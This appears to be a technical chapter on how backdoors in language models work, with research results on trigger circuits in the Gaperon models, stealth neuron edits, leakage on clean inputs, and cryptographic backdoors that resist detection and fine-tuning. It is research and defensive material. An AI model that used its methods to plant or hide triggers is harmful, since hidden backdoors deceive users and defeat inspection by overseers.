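Researchers find the parts of a learned gate by changing a value inside the model and measuring the effect on the payload. The most detailed results come from the Gaperon models, whose harmless switch from English to French is easy to measure.

### Measuring what a component contributes

Activation patching, which Krčo and colleagues used on their speech backdoor, takes three runs in a language model:

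1. In the triggered run, the input ends with the trigger, and the researchers store the model's internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they destroy the trigger, for example by replacing its token embeddings with random noise. The model then continues in English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one internal value with the one stored from the triggered run.

If the output moves back towards French, that value carries information about the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues measure the movement with the logit difference LD, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones:

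Recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted)

Papers on this method often call the triggered run "clean", which is the opposite of what the word means here.

In the earlier example with two tokens, LD is 6 when the gate is fully open and −4 when it is closed. A patch that opens the gate to g = 0.3 gives an LD of −1. English is still the more likely next token, but the recovery is 30%, because recovery equals g in this simple case.

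Patching can show that a component restores the payload by itself, but not that the payload needs that component. Ablation tests this by starting from the triggered run and removing the component's contribution, usually by replacing it with its value from the corrupted run or its average value.

Restoring a component in a corrupted input and removing it from a triggered input can give opposite results about its importance. In the AND gate ReLU(a + b − 1), restoring only a gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a recovery of 0%. Removing only a also gives 0, but this is a loss of 100%. A low recovery therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

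### Early results from GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) tried to locate learned backdoors in small models. They trained three-layer toy models on lists of positive and negative words, where one positive word triggered a switch to negative ones. They also fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium to write toxic text after a three-word phrase.

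In the toy models, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time with its average. Doing this to any of the three MLPs stopped the trigger from producing negative words. The effect was weaker in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the attack success rate, measured as the average toxicity score after the trigger, from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the output of the attention module in any of layers 2 to 8 left the rate between 0.23 and 0.29. Replacing the output of either module in layer 1 made the model incoherent, so those results are of little use for understanding the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the early MLPs and the trigger's embeddings matter most.

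The backdoor the researchers studied was weak, with a success rate of 0.29. Activation patching gave no clear answer in the toy models, apparently because values from another input disrupted the whole network. Another test also fits poorly with a gate in the early layers. When they froze the weights of a single MLP during the poisoned training, the success rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. If the gate depended mainly on the early MLPs, freezing the one in layer 2 should have weakened it more than freezing the one in layer 22. They suggest that freezing may have changed how the whole model learned, in which case the test can't locate the gate. They warn that their findings may not hold for stronger backdoors or larger models.

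### The French trigger in Gaperon

Kulumba and colleagues studied a much stronger backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Most of their experiments used 100 prompts. They describe a circuit that assembles the trigger in the early layers, carries a signal through the middle layers and converts it into French in the last layers.

#### Assembling nine tokens

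The trigger is nine tokens long, and the model predicts the next token at the last trigger position. Copying the residual stream from the triggered run at all nine positions restores the switch to French from layer 0 onwards. Copying it at only the last position does almost nothing in the earliest layers, but recovery rises steeply across layers 3 to 7. Attention heads in those layers must be moving information from the other eight positions to the last one.

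Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. Every head's effect was close to zero when the nine tokens were in random order.

They take this as evidence that many heads share the work. That is plausible, but an AND gate would also produce small recoveries, because one head can't complete the trigger alone. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports the reverse test on other backdoored language models, where forcing one head in the most sensitive layers to spread its attention evenly reduced the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. This is compatible with the 3% in Gaperon, which measures how much one head can restore rather than how much is lost without it. Disabling the early Gaperon heads one at a time would show whether the two circuits differ.

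The range of layers also depends on how the experimenters corrupt the trigger. Random noise made the model write degenerate text, such as repeated characters and code fragments, in six of ten cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger tokens. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave patching results within about 3 percentage points of each other. But at layer 3, copying the last position recovered 47% with common words instead of 1% with noise, so that position may already hold much of the trigger at that layer.

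Another experiment suggests that the assembly starts even earlier and finishes later, so layers 3 to 7 are only an approximate range. Cutting off attention to the trigger tokens in layer 0 was enough to prevent the switch. Cutting it off only in the late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as the researchers extended the cut back to layer 17.

#### Changing the word order

The trigger has three words, A, B and C. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged them while keeping the tokens inside each word in order:

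| Word order | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The paper reports that five of the six orders, including the original, reach at least 96%. Four rearrangements therefore work almost as well as the original trigger, while the full reversal works less well.

Shuffling all nine tokens across the words had a much larger effect, reducing the share of prompts in which the model favoured French from 98% with the intact trigger to 12%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads first join the tokens of each word, which requires the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position. A sum, like the simple AND gate, gives the same result in any order.

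A plain sum would not explain why the full reversal does worse. One suggested explanation is that the reversal puts the words in positions that later heads are not tuned to. The reversal is also the only rearrangement in which no two words keep their original relative order. Perhaps some heads respond to pairs of words in sequence, and one correct pair is usually enough. Testing the trigger with one word missing would help show how much of it the gate needs.

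*Gaperon* describes no training samples in which the text continues in English after a reordered phrase, so training probably did little to teach the model to ignore these near misses.

#### Crossing the middle layers

Restoring the output of any single MLP between layers 5 and 30 moved the model away from French by 5% to 20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the restored value and its corrupted surroundings, a common problem with patching. They conclude that no MLP in this range usefully processes the signal. The attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but the result varied so much between prompts that they could not establish what that attention does. Their description of the middle layers as simply passing the signal on may therefore be incomplete.

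They also trained linear probes at each layer to tell French from English. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 100% at the last layer. But corrupting the last position at any layer prevented the switch to French, so the information needed for it was present throughout.

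That corruption test is weak evidence that the last position carries the signal. The last position holds the final trigger token and is where the model makes its prediction, so corrupting it would probably stop the switch under almost any explanation. The patching results are better evidence. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions also made little difference, so by then the model no longer depended on them.

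Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, which they estimated by averaging the differences between 30 French sentences and their English equivalents. They caution that these differences point in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the trigger, the natural French direction is too poorly defined to support the claim of orthogonality.

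The probes also learned from 30 sentence pairs, and many different boundaries can separate 60 examples in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A probe may therefore rely on one sign of French and ignore others. The experiments show that probes trained on ordinary French can miss the trigger's signal, but the signal may still have something in common with ordinary French.

#### Producing French

The MLP in the last layer has by far the largest effect of any single component. Copying its output from the triggered run into the corrupted run closes about 62% of the gap in logit difference between the two runs. The logit difference is typically about −0.9 in the corrupted run and +5.5 in the triggered run, so this patch would raise it to roughly +3, which strongly favours French.

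The signal has most of its direct effect on the logits in the last MLP, where Zeng and colleagues also put their hand-edited neurons. The 62% does not mean that most of the gate is in that layer, because the copied output depends on everything the earlier layers did in the triggered run, including detecting the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues believe that this MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The probe results fit that view, since the probes classify triggered text as French again at the last layer. Comparing which neurons are active in the two cases would test it more directly.

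### Attention heads shared with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They compared the real triggers with ten fake Latin phrases of matching length for each language, and used patching to find the ten heads that best distinguished real from fake. They then removed the triggers and compared English passages with their translations to find the ten heads that carry the most information about the text's language.

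The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two groups as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, so the groups shared three to six of their top ten heads. Randomly chosen heads would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap was five heads for French and six for German. The language heads were much the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoning did not create them.

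The shared heads also produce somewhat similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the target language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs in these two situations for the head with the greatest overlap. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in most cases. It was 0.37 for French in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

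Disabling the shared heads gave less clear results. The models became worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, but the two larger models were hardly affected on French. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The shared heads evidently carry information about French, but at least the larger models can predict it without them.

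In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that most clearly serve both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found earlier heads, but they patched individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so the two studies mostly examined different parts of the circuit. Their findings largely agree where they overlap. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms early, within the first 7.5–12.5% of this model's depth, or roughly the first four layers. One of the heads that respond to both the French and German triggers is in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues found their unexplained attention effect.

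Lasnier and colleagues patched individual heads but not MLPs, so their ranking of heads doesn't show how much the heads matter compared with the rest of the model. The shared heads could rank highest and still contribute much less than the last MLP.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the output

Heads and MLPs are large components, and each may do several jobs. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller pieces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

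x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and h_j is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had 32,768 or 131,072 features.

Antoun and colleagues searched for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary training text or on requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help rule out features for French in general, which would probably respond to them too. They scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

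They then tested whether the features control the output. Removing a feature means setting its strength to zero in a triggered prompt. Adding one means adding its direction to the model's internal values on a clean prompt. These are the best results for layer 15 from autoencoders trained on text with extra examples of the triggers:

| Trigger | Source of the feature | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removing features |
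|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sources contain near-perfect detectors, but only features from the residual stream have a large effect on the output. This makes sense because each module adds its output to the residual stream. By layer 15, the stream already contains the trigger's signal. That layer's attention and MLP modules can use the signal to compute their outputs, but deleting those outputs leaves the original signal in place.

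The figures in each row can come from different autoencoders, and the best results look more reliable than they are. Only one of the four residual-stream autoencoders tested at this layer had a feature that reliably turned English into French. That feature succeeded on 89% of clean prompts, compared with at most 4% for the other autoencoders. Two of the four could not be used for a removal test, because replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's approximation already stopped most of the switching. In the successful case, removing the selected features reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English.

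The pattern reverses at the end of the network. The best French feature in the residual stream after the last MLP was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from the trigger. Removing it and two similar features did not reduce the switching rate, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret such features as reflecting a language choice already made.

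#### Trigger features and language features

For German, removing features could stop the switch completely, but adding them at layer 15 produced German in at most 7% of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little German for one direction to be enough to cause the switch.

Another of their results makes this explanation less convincing. One of the autoencoders they trained on text without triggers had a residual-stream feature at layer 15 that switched 93% of clean prompts to German, so a single direction can be enough. It is more likely that the features that best identify the trigger differ from the one that best controls the output language, even though all of them are in the same layer.

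The French and German triggers also share some detectors. In the autoencoder that gave the best French results, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. In the larger model, the triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. The smaller model had no shared strong detectors. A feature that responds to both triggers cannot by itself determine which language follows, so some other part of the signal must do that.

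### A new route into existing machinery

These studies fit a new gate connected to existing components better than they fit a separate hidden module. In the gate equation, g is new, but the model already had most of m.

There is fairly strong evidence that the trigger works through a new gate rather than the mechanism that handles ordinary requests for French. Shuffling the trigger's tokens removes the effect, and the best detectors do not respond to ordinary translation requests. Probes for French also do not detect the signal as it passes through the middle layers.

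The evidence for an existing module is more indirect. Some late heads serve both the trigger and ordinary language, and the residual stream after the last MLP resembles that of a model writing French for any other reason. The 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger also seem far too few to teach a model French or German from nothing. German made up less than 1% of the training text, but even half a percent of the 2 to 4 trillion tokens would be 10 to 20 billion tokens of ordinary German. The German trigger worked in 98.3% of cases in the 8-billion-parameter model, almost as often as the French one.

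Accounts of "hijacked" language circuits and of an "orthogonal" trigger signal therefore differ mostly because they describe different layers. The signal can be distinct from the language circuits in the middle of the network and still share components with them near the end. All three studies place the point where the signal joins the language circuits late in the network, but they disagree about how much the late heads and the last MLP each contribute.

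The evidence for this account is weakest in the French case. Disabling the shared heads had little effect on French in the larger models, and nobody has compared the individual neurons that the last MLP uses for triggered and ordinary French. If the gate is new and the module is shared, removing the trigger's features should stop the switch to French but leave ordinary French intact. Antoun and colleagues showed that the model returns to English when they remove those features, but they tested only English prompts. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position can also make the model write nonsense, and they did not measure the damage to ordinary French.

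### How far the Gaperon results apply

The three Gaperon studies come from the same research group at Inria in Paris and use the same family of models. Kulumba and colleagues studied only one model size and could not interpret their patching results for the German trigger, although that trigger works well. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable autoencoders for the largest model. They also tried Apertus, another model family with a planted language trigger, but its trigger did not work reliably in early tests. The Apertus developers had included only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

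A change of language is also an unusually easy payload to connect to existing mechanisms. The model already writes French and has to choose a language for every text it continues, so the gate only needs to influence that choice. A trigger that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse could work similarly, because the model often already has the necessary knowledge. But if the payload is an exact, unfamiliar string, the model has to learn and store it from the poisoned examples, so at least part of m would be new.

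The type of trigger also affects which components matter. Attention heads don't have to combine tokens from several positions to detect a single-token trigger, which may be one reason Lamparth and Reuel found MLPs so important in their toy models. A trigger based on length has no particular tokens to combine.

Some independent evidence suggests that early and widely distributed detection is not unique to Gaperon. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer when a trigger phrase was present. Khilar found traces of the trigger in the early layers' weights, but restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. In a 32-layer model, no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. The circuit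 evidently had several ways to detect the trigger within those early layers.

These were small models with an artificial task, and Khilar did not test whether the payload used components the model already had. The early part of the Gaperon account therefore has some support from experiments with a different payload and training method, but the late part has very little. Antoun and colleagues expect the division into detecting a trigger, carrying its signal and producing the payload to apply more widely than any particular layer or feature. That seems reasonable, but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing circuits or need new ones.

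## Why ordinary inputs are mostly unaffected

When researchers report that a gate leaves ordinary inputs alone, their assurance may be exact, bounded or measured.

An exact guarantee holds when clean inputs never use the changed part of the network. For example, if only a rare token's embedding row is edited, text without that token goes through the same calculation as before. Similarly, a ReLU neuron adds exactly zero when its input sum stays below its threshold. The guarantee applies only while the gate is shut, and doesn't cover how often the gate opens by accident or what the network lost if the editor overwrote something to make room.

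A *bounded* assurance is a proven limit on how often the gate opens or how far it can move the output. It holds only if the proof's assumptions are true of the model and its inputs, which can be hard to check.

A *measured* assurance is a test in which the payload did not appear. The Nemotron test by Zeng and colleagues, for example, is consistent with a leakage rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, a service running a million similar sessions a day would produce the payload about 1,400 times a day. Kinds of input that the testers left out might produce it more often.

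People who download a model usually have only measured assurance, because the other two kinds require knowing which part of the network someone changed.

### Narrow detectors in high dimensions

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies edits that change a model's response to a single prompt. The editor overwrites one neuron so that it detects the prompt and produces a new response. The same method can be used to correct a known error or to attack the model.

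The method relies on the normalisation step before each MLP, which in effect rescales every vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters. Let τ be the direction for the chosen prompt and x the direction for some other prompt, both with length 1. In its simplest form, the detector computes

α(x · τ − 1 + θ)

where θ is a small tolerance and α sets the steepness. With the values used in the experiments, θ = 0.005 and α = 10,000. An exact match gives 50. A perpendicular direction gives −9,950, for which even a soft gate such as SiLU outputs effectively zero. The detector responds only if x is within about 5.7° of τ.

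In two dimensions, a random direction falls that close to τ 3.2% of the time. The chance drops to 0.25% in three dimensions and 0.02% in four, and each further dimension reduces it by a factor of at least ten. With thousands of dimensions, a neuron tuned to one direction would practically never respond to a random one.

#### Intrinsic dimension

The directions in a real model are not random. Prompts with similar wording or subjects crowd together, so the number of dimensions overstates how well a detector can separate them. Sutton and colleagues therefore measure an *intrinsic dimension*:

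n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y) · y ≥ δ )

Here x and y are the directions for two prompts drawn independently from a distribution D, and P is the probability that they meet the condition in brackets. For directions of length 1, the condition means that their cosine similarity is at least 1 + δ. Each additional unit of n halves the chance that two random prompts are this similar. The definition also applies to points of different lengths. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, n(D, 0) equals d. In the language models tested, n was typically much lower than the number of dimensions and highest about halfway through the network.

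Their theorem says that a prompt drawn from D activates the detector with probability

P(activation) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension at δ = 2θ(θ − 2). With n = 9 the limit is about 3.1%, and with n = 19 it is about 0.1%.

If two prompts both activate the simple detector above, each is within 5.7° of τ, so they are within about 11.5° of each other. At θ = 0.005, the theorem's δ corresponds to exactly this doubled angle. The probability that two independent prompts both activate the detector is P(activation)², and this cannot exceed the probability that two random prompts are within 11.5° of each other. That probability is 2^(−(1 + n)), and taking the square root of both sides gives the theorem's bound.

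#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a fixed trigger and test prompts drawn at random from one distribution. Random Wikipedia sentences rarely resemble the trigger, so a low limit for Wikipedia text is weak evidence about prompts that do. In practice, the limit also depends on an estimate of n from a sample, so it is partly a measurement.

The theorem also applies to only one position in each prompt, whereas an MLP neuron runs at every position. A detector that activates at 0.1% of positions would activate about once, on average, in a text of 1,000 tokens.

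The limit depends strongly on the tolerance, θ. At θ = 0.05, the limit was around 10% or more in most layers of the tested models. At θ = 0.005, it was close to zero in the middle and later layers. Detectors in early layers were less selective, as expected from their lower intrinsic dimension.

Measured false-positive rates were very low in the layers that suited the method. Sutton and colleagues built detectors for 1,000 factual prompts and ran them on thousands of varied documents. They recorded no false activations in Llama 3 or GPT-J, and an average rate of 0.016% in Mamba. In another test, they added a block of 10,000 detectors to each model and reported false-positive rates between 0.02% and 0.08% on 10,877 other factual prompts. The theorem's limits for those prompts were between 0.18% and 0.48%, but they apply to a single detector. Added up over 10,000 detectors, they come to far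 more than 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee the low rate measured for the whole block.

This selectivity is a drawback when a trigger needs to work in many contexts. The detectors seldom responded even to the same prompt with different typing errors. A detector this narrow would also miss most occurrences of a trigger whose key varies from sentence to sentence, as it does in *BadEdit*.

An edited model's output can also change when the detector does not fire, because the new neuron replaces an old one. In later layers, removing the old neuron caused most of the small output change that Sutton and colleagues measured.

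### A bound for dormant neurons

Zeng and colleagues' theorem for their Lazarus edits accounts separately for removing old neurons and adding new ones. It uses an intermediate *clamped* model, in which the selected dormant neurons contribute nothing.

The theorem measures change by total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

where p and q are next-token distributions and the sum runs over all tokens. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no tokens in common.

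The selected neurons are κ-dormant if clamping them changes the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of at most κ, over a chosen set of positions in clean text. If the theorem's other conditions hold, then for any ε above zero there are replacement weights that produce the payload after the trigger and satisfy

mean TV from the original model ≤ √(κ/2) + ε

on those same positions.

The first term comes from removing the old neurons. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by √(KL/2) at each position. The average of these square roots cannot exceed the square root of the average, so the mean TV is at most √(κ/2). For κ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.022.

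The second term in the change comes from the new neurons. A neuron whose weighted sum is −8 on a clean input still has an activation of about 0.02. Doubling the detecting and scaling weights makes the sum −16 and reduces the activation to about 0.00003. Large enough weights can therefore bring this term below any chosen ε.

With κ = 0.001, the edit therefore moves at most about 2.2 percentage points of probability on average, plus ε. Changes at a few positions can be larger, since a KL divergence of 1 at one position in a thousand and zero elsewhere also averages 0.001.

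#### Separable and covered inputs

The main extra condition is that triggered and clean inputs are separable. For each neuron, some weighted sum of the model's internal values must be clearly positive at that neuron's step of the payload, and clearly negative at every other step and on every clean position in the chosen set. This condition is stricter than the probe tests, which used an adjustable threshold and did not have to separate the payload's steps from one another.

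The fitted edits may not meet this condition, because the fitting formula reduces the typical size of the weighted sums on clean inputs but does not force all of them to be negative. The theorem also assumes that the MLP's output goes directly into the residual stream, whereas Gemma normalises it first. The theorem therefore shows that well-behaved edits can exist, but not that the edits in the experiments are well-behaved.

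The guarantee applies only to "covered" inputs, meaning the clean text positions that the editor sampled. The clean training data for the Nemotron model contained about 2.5 million positions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them for the final choice of neurons. Zeng and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee zero leakage or cover other inputs that users might send.

#### Measured divergence

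The measured KL divergence compares the original model directly with the edited one, so it includes both kinds of change and is not an estimate of κ. For the Nemotron model, it was 0.0180 with 23 fitting sessions and 0.0022 with 2,405. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean TV on the test prompts was at most 0.095 and 0.033 respectively. For Qwen, more data reduced the divergence only slightly, from 0.0026 to 0.0024.

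These figures are for edits refined by gradient descent. For one Nemotron trigger, the version set by formula alone had a divergence of 2.82, compared with 5.8 for fully opening the gate in the English–French example. Even so, the payload never appeared on clean inputs. Zeng and colleagues explain that large output weights can amplify the small activations that remain when a gate is nearly closed. Refinement reduced the Nemotron trigger's divergence to 0.0022.

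Even the refined edits may have made the model somewhat less capable. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a modest loss of ability.

### Partial and altered triggers

Learned gates are often much less selective than these hand-built detectors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters to output a fixed phrase when the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger five tokens long. The researchers then tested random selections of those tokens on prompts that were not in the training data.

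In the smallest model, from the Gemma family, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. A vertical bar alone was enough. If each bar is a separate token, bars make up 40% of the trigger's tokens, which would account for most of that result. The Llama models often responded to three or more trigger tokens, while the Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to inputs similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between this tolerance for inexact triggers and model size or fine-tuning method. The Gaperon models also tolerated inexact triggers, responding to reordered trigger words.

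#### Trigger specificity in code models

A July 2026 preprint compared two kinds of trigger in a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python. Some triggers were specific comments, and others were changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable or an assertion that does nothing. Each trigger had an assigned payload, a fixed line of unwanted code.

The preprint measures *trigger specificity* by dividing the average rate at which triggers produce their own payloads by the average rate at which they produce other triggers' payloads. With 5% poisoned examples, the comment triggers scored 268 and the structural triggers 1.25. The low score somewhat overstates the confusion, because the five structural triggers shared three payloads, so the test could count a trigger's own payload as another's too. But this affects only 4 of the 20 cross-comparisons, and the renamed-variable trigger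 also produced payloads assigned only to other triggers in 16% to 29% of cases.

In a second test, each model learned only one structural trigger, and the researchers then showed it the others. According to the abstract, the models produced a payload on 42% to 55% of these unseen patterns. In the full results, four of the five models did so in 35% to 55% of cases, but the fifth, trained on renamed functions, did so in at most 7%.

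The fifth model's low response to other triggers is weak evidence that it learned a more specific trigger, which is how the preprint explains this exception. In the same test, the model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, although another table gives its success rate as 55.5%.

The preprint concludes that the other four models learned to respond to unusual-looking code in general. This is plausible, but the results do not show how often these single-trigger models produced a payload on clean code. The model trained on rewritten numbers responded to each structural trigger, including its own, 45% to 49% of the time, and it might have responded to ordinary code almost as often.

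Comments were more specific, but they did not need to match exactly. Models trained on one comment produced the payload after 14.5% to 22% of unseen plain-English paraphrases.

### Payloads on clean inputs

The same experiments show a payload spreading to inputs without any trigger. These are the results for models trained on three comment triggers:

| Poisoned share of training examples | Attack success rate | Leakage rate |
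|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 16.5% |

Raising the share of poisoned examples above 5% increased leakage without making the triggers work better. At 5%, the leakage rate for the structural triggers was already 17.5%.

This leakage may occur because a model trained to continue poisoned code also learns to write the trigger. Given clean code, it could add one of the trigger comments itself and then produce the payload. The leakage rate would then rise with the share of poisoned examples, as it did here. Checking whether the leaked outputs contain the comments would test this explanation.

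The models' ability to predict clean code and their scores for generating it hardly changed, even at the 20% share. An evaluation that reported only these standard quality measures would have missed a payload that appeared in about one in six clean cases.

### Training on near misses

Partial triggers often work because training gives the model no reason to reject them. Take a sigmoid gate σ(z) that reads the two tokens of a trigger as a and b, as in the earlier AND gate. If the training data contains only the full trigger and text with neither token, the model might learn

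z = 4a + 4b − 4

This gives z = 4 for the full trigger, which opens the gate to 98.2%, and z = −4 for text with neither token, which opens it to 1.8%. Both results are good, but with only one token, z is 0 and the gate is half open.

The weights z = 8a − 4 fit the same training data equally well, but they let the first token open the gate by itself, and the second has no effect. Training may produce weights like these if one token is easier to detect. That could be why the small Gemma model responded to a vertical bar alone.

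Now add examples with only one of the two tokens, paired with normal outputs. Neither set of weights fits them, but this one does:

z = 8a + 8b − 12

The full trigger still gives 4, while one token alone gives −4 and an input with neither token gives −12. In terms of the earlier AND gates, the near misses have moved the threshold on a + b from 1 to 1.5 and made the gate steeper.

As usual, the higher threshold also weakens the gate's response to triggers that are not detected clearly. When both readings are 0.7, the original gate opens to 83% and the new one to 31%. The model could avoid this loss by learning to detect the tokens more clearly, which usually means changing earlier layers too.

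Several experiments described earlier used this principle. The DeepPayload team included images with unrelated objects pasted into them, and Wen and colleagues added texts just below their length threshold. Zeng and colleagues dealt with a less obvious near miss. In some of their training examples, the payload came directly after the marker that ends a model's reasoning, so the gate could have learned to respond to that marker. They therefore penalised the edited model whenever it gave payload tokens a higher probability than the original model did after the same marker in clean text.

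Near-miss training works best for the near misses included in the training data. The two-token trigger in the example has only two kinds of near miss. A five-token trigger has 30 incomplete combinations, before counting changes in order, spelling or meaning, and a structural pattern in code has no definite list of near misses.

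## Gates that check a cryptographic key

An inspector can read a cryptographic gate's condition in full and still have no practical way to find an input that satisfies it. With the gates described so far, by contrast, anyone who understands the detector can usually work out which inputs open the gate. For example, a formula for detecting a checkerboard also describes the checkerboard.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, begin with a gate that is easy to open for anyone who can inspect it. It divides the numbers in the input into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. The gate opens only if the n results match a stored pattern of n bits. If the pattern is random, a given input matches it with probability 2^(−n), which for n = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. But anyone who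 reads the stored pattern can make an input match it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

### One-way functions and signatures

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Another is a cryptographic hash, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. A gate could store the hash of its trigger and compare it with the hash of part of the input. Someone who inspected the gate would learn the hash but not the trigger, unless the trigger were short or common enough to guess. However, anyone who saw one input containing the trigger could copy the trigger.

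A *digital signature* solves this problem with two keys. The owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use a public verification key to check that the signature matches the message. Someone who has the verification key and has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

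Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input x as a message w, a bit y and a signature σ. If σ is a valid signature for w and y together, the backdoored model outputs (−1)^y, the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it outputs f(x) as usual. This is the replacement form of the gate equation, with the result of the signature check as g.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps the signing key and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested. These changes encode a signature on the rest of the application, so they don't work for another customer.

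### Four separate claims

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h̃ and a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. In the *black-box* version, the test can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the *white-box* version, it also receives all the weights.

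People often treat four claims about hidden gates as one. The signature gate shows why they are different:

- *Nobody can find the trigger.* This holds even for someone who has the weights, because finding an input that opens the gate would mean forging a signature.
- *Nobody can notice the gate.* This holds only for black-box tests. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to disguise the signature check, so someone who inspects the network may recognise it.
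- *Nobody can elicit the payload.* This fails for someone who has the weights and recognises the check. They can force its result to "valid", much as in activation patching, and see the payload without knowing a trigger.
- *Nobody can remove the gate.* This also fails, because the same person can delete the check.

Fine-tuning may leave the gate in place. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but small changes to any single weight don't affect its output. The gradient measures the effects of such changes, so it is zero for every loss function, and gradient descent changes nothing. If someone rebuilt a whole network this way, the user would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The proof doesn't cover resetting the weights and retraining.

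### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

To hide a backdoor from white-box tests, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks with a random first layer that training never changes. In the *random Fourier features* method, the classifier outputs the sign of

Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i and the numbers b_i at random and trains only the output weights w_i. A dishonest trainer draws the random values from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret direction. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign. A sum of 0.5 becomes about −0.5, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

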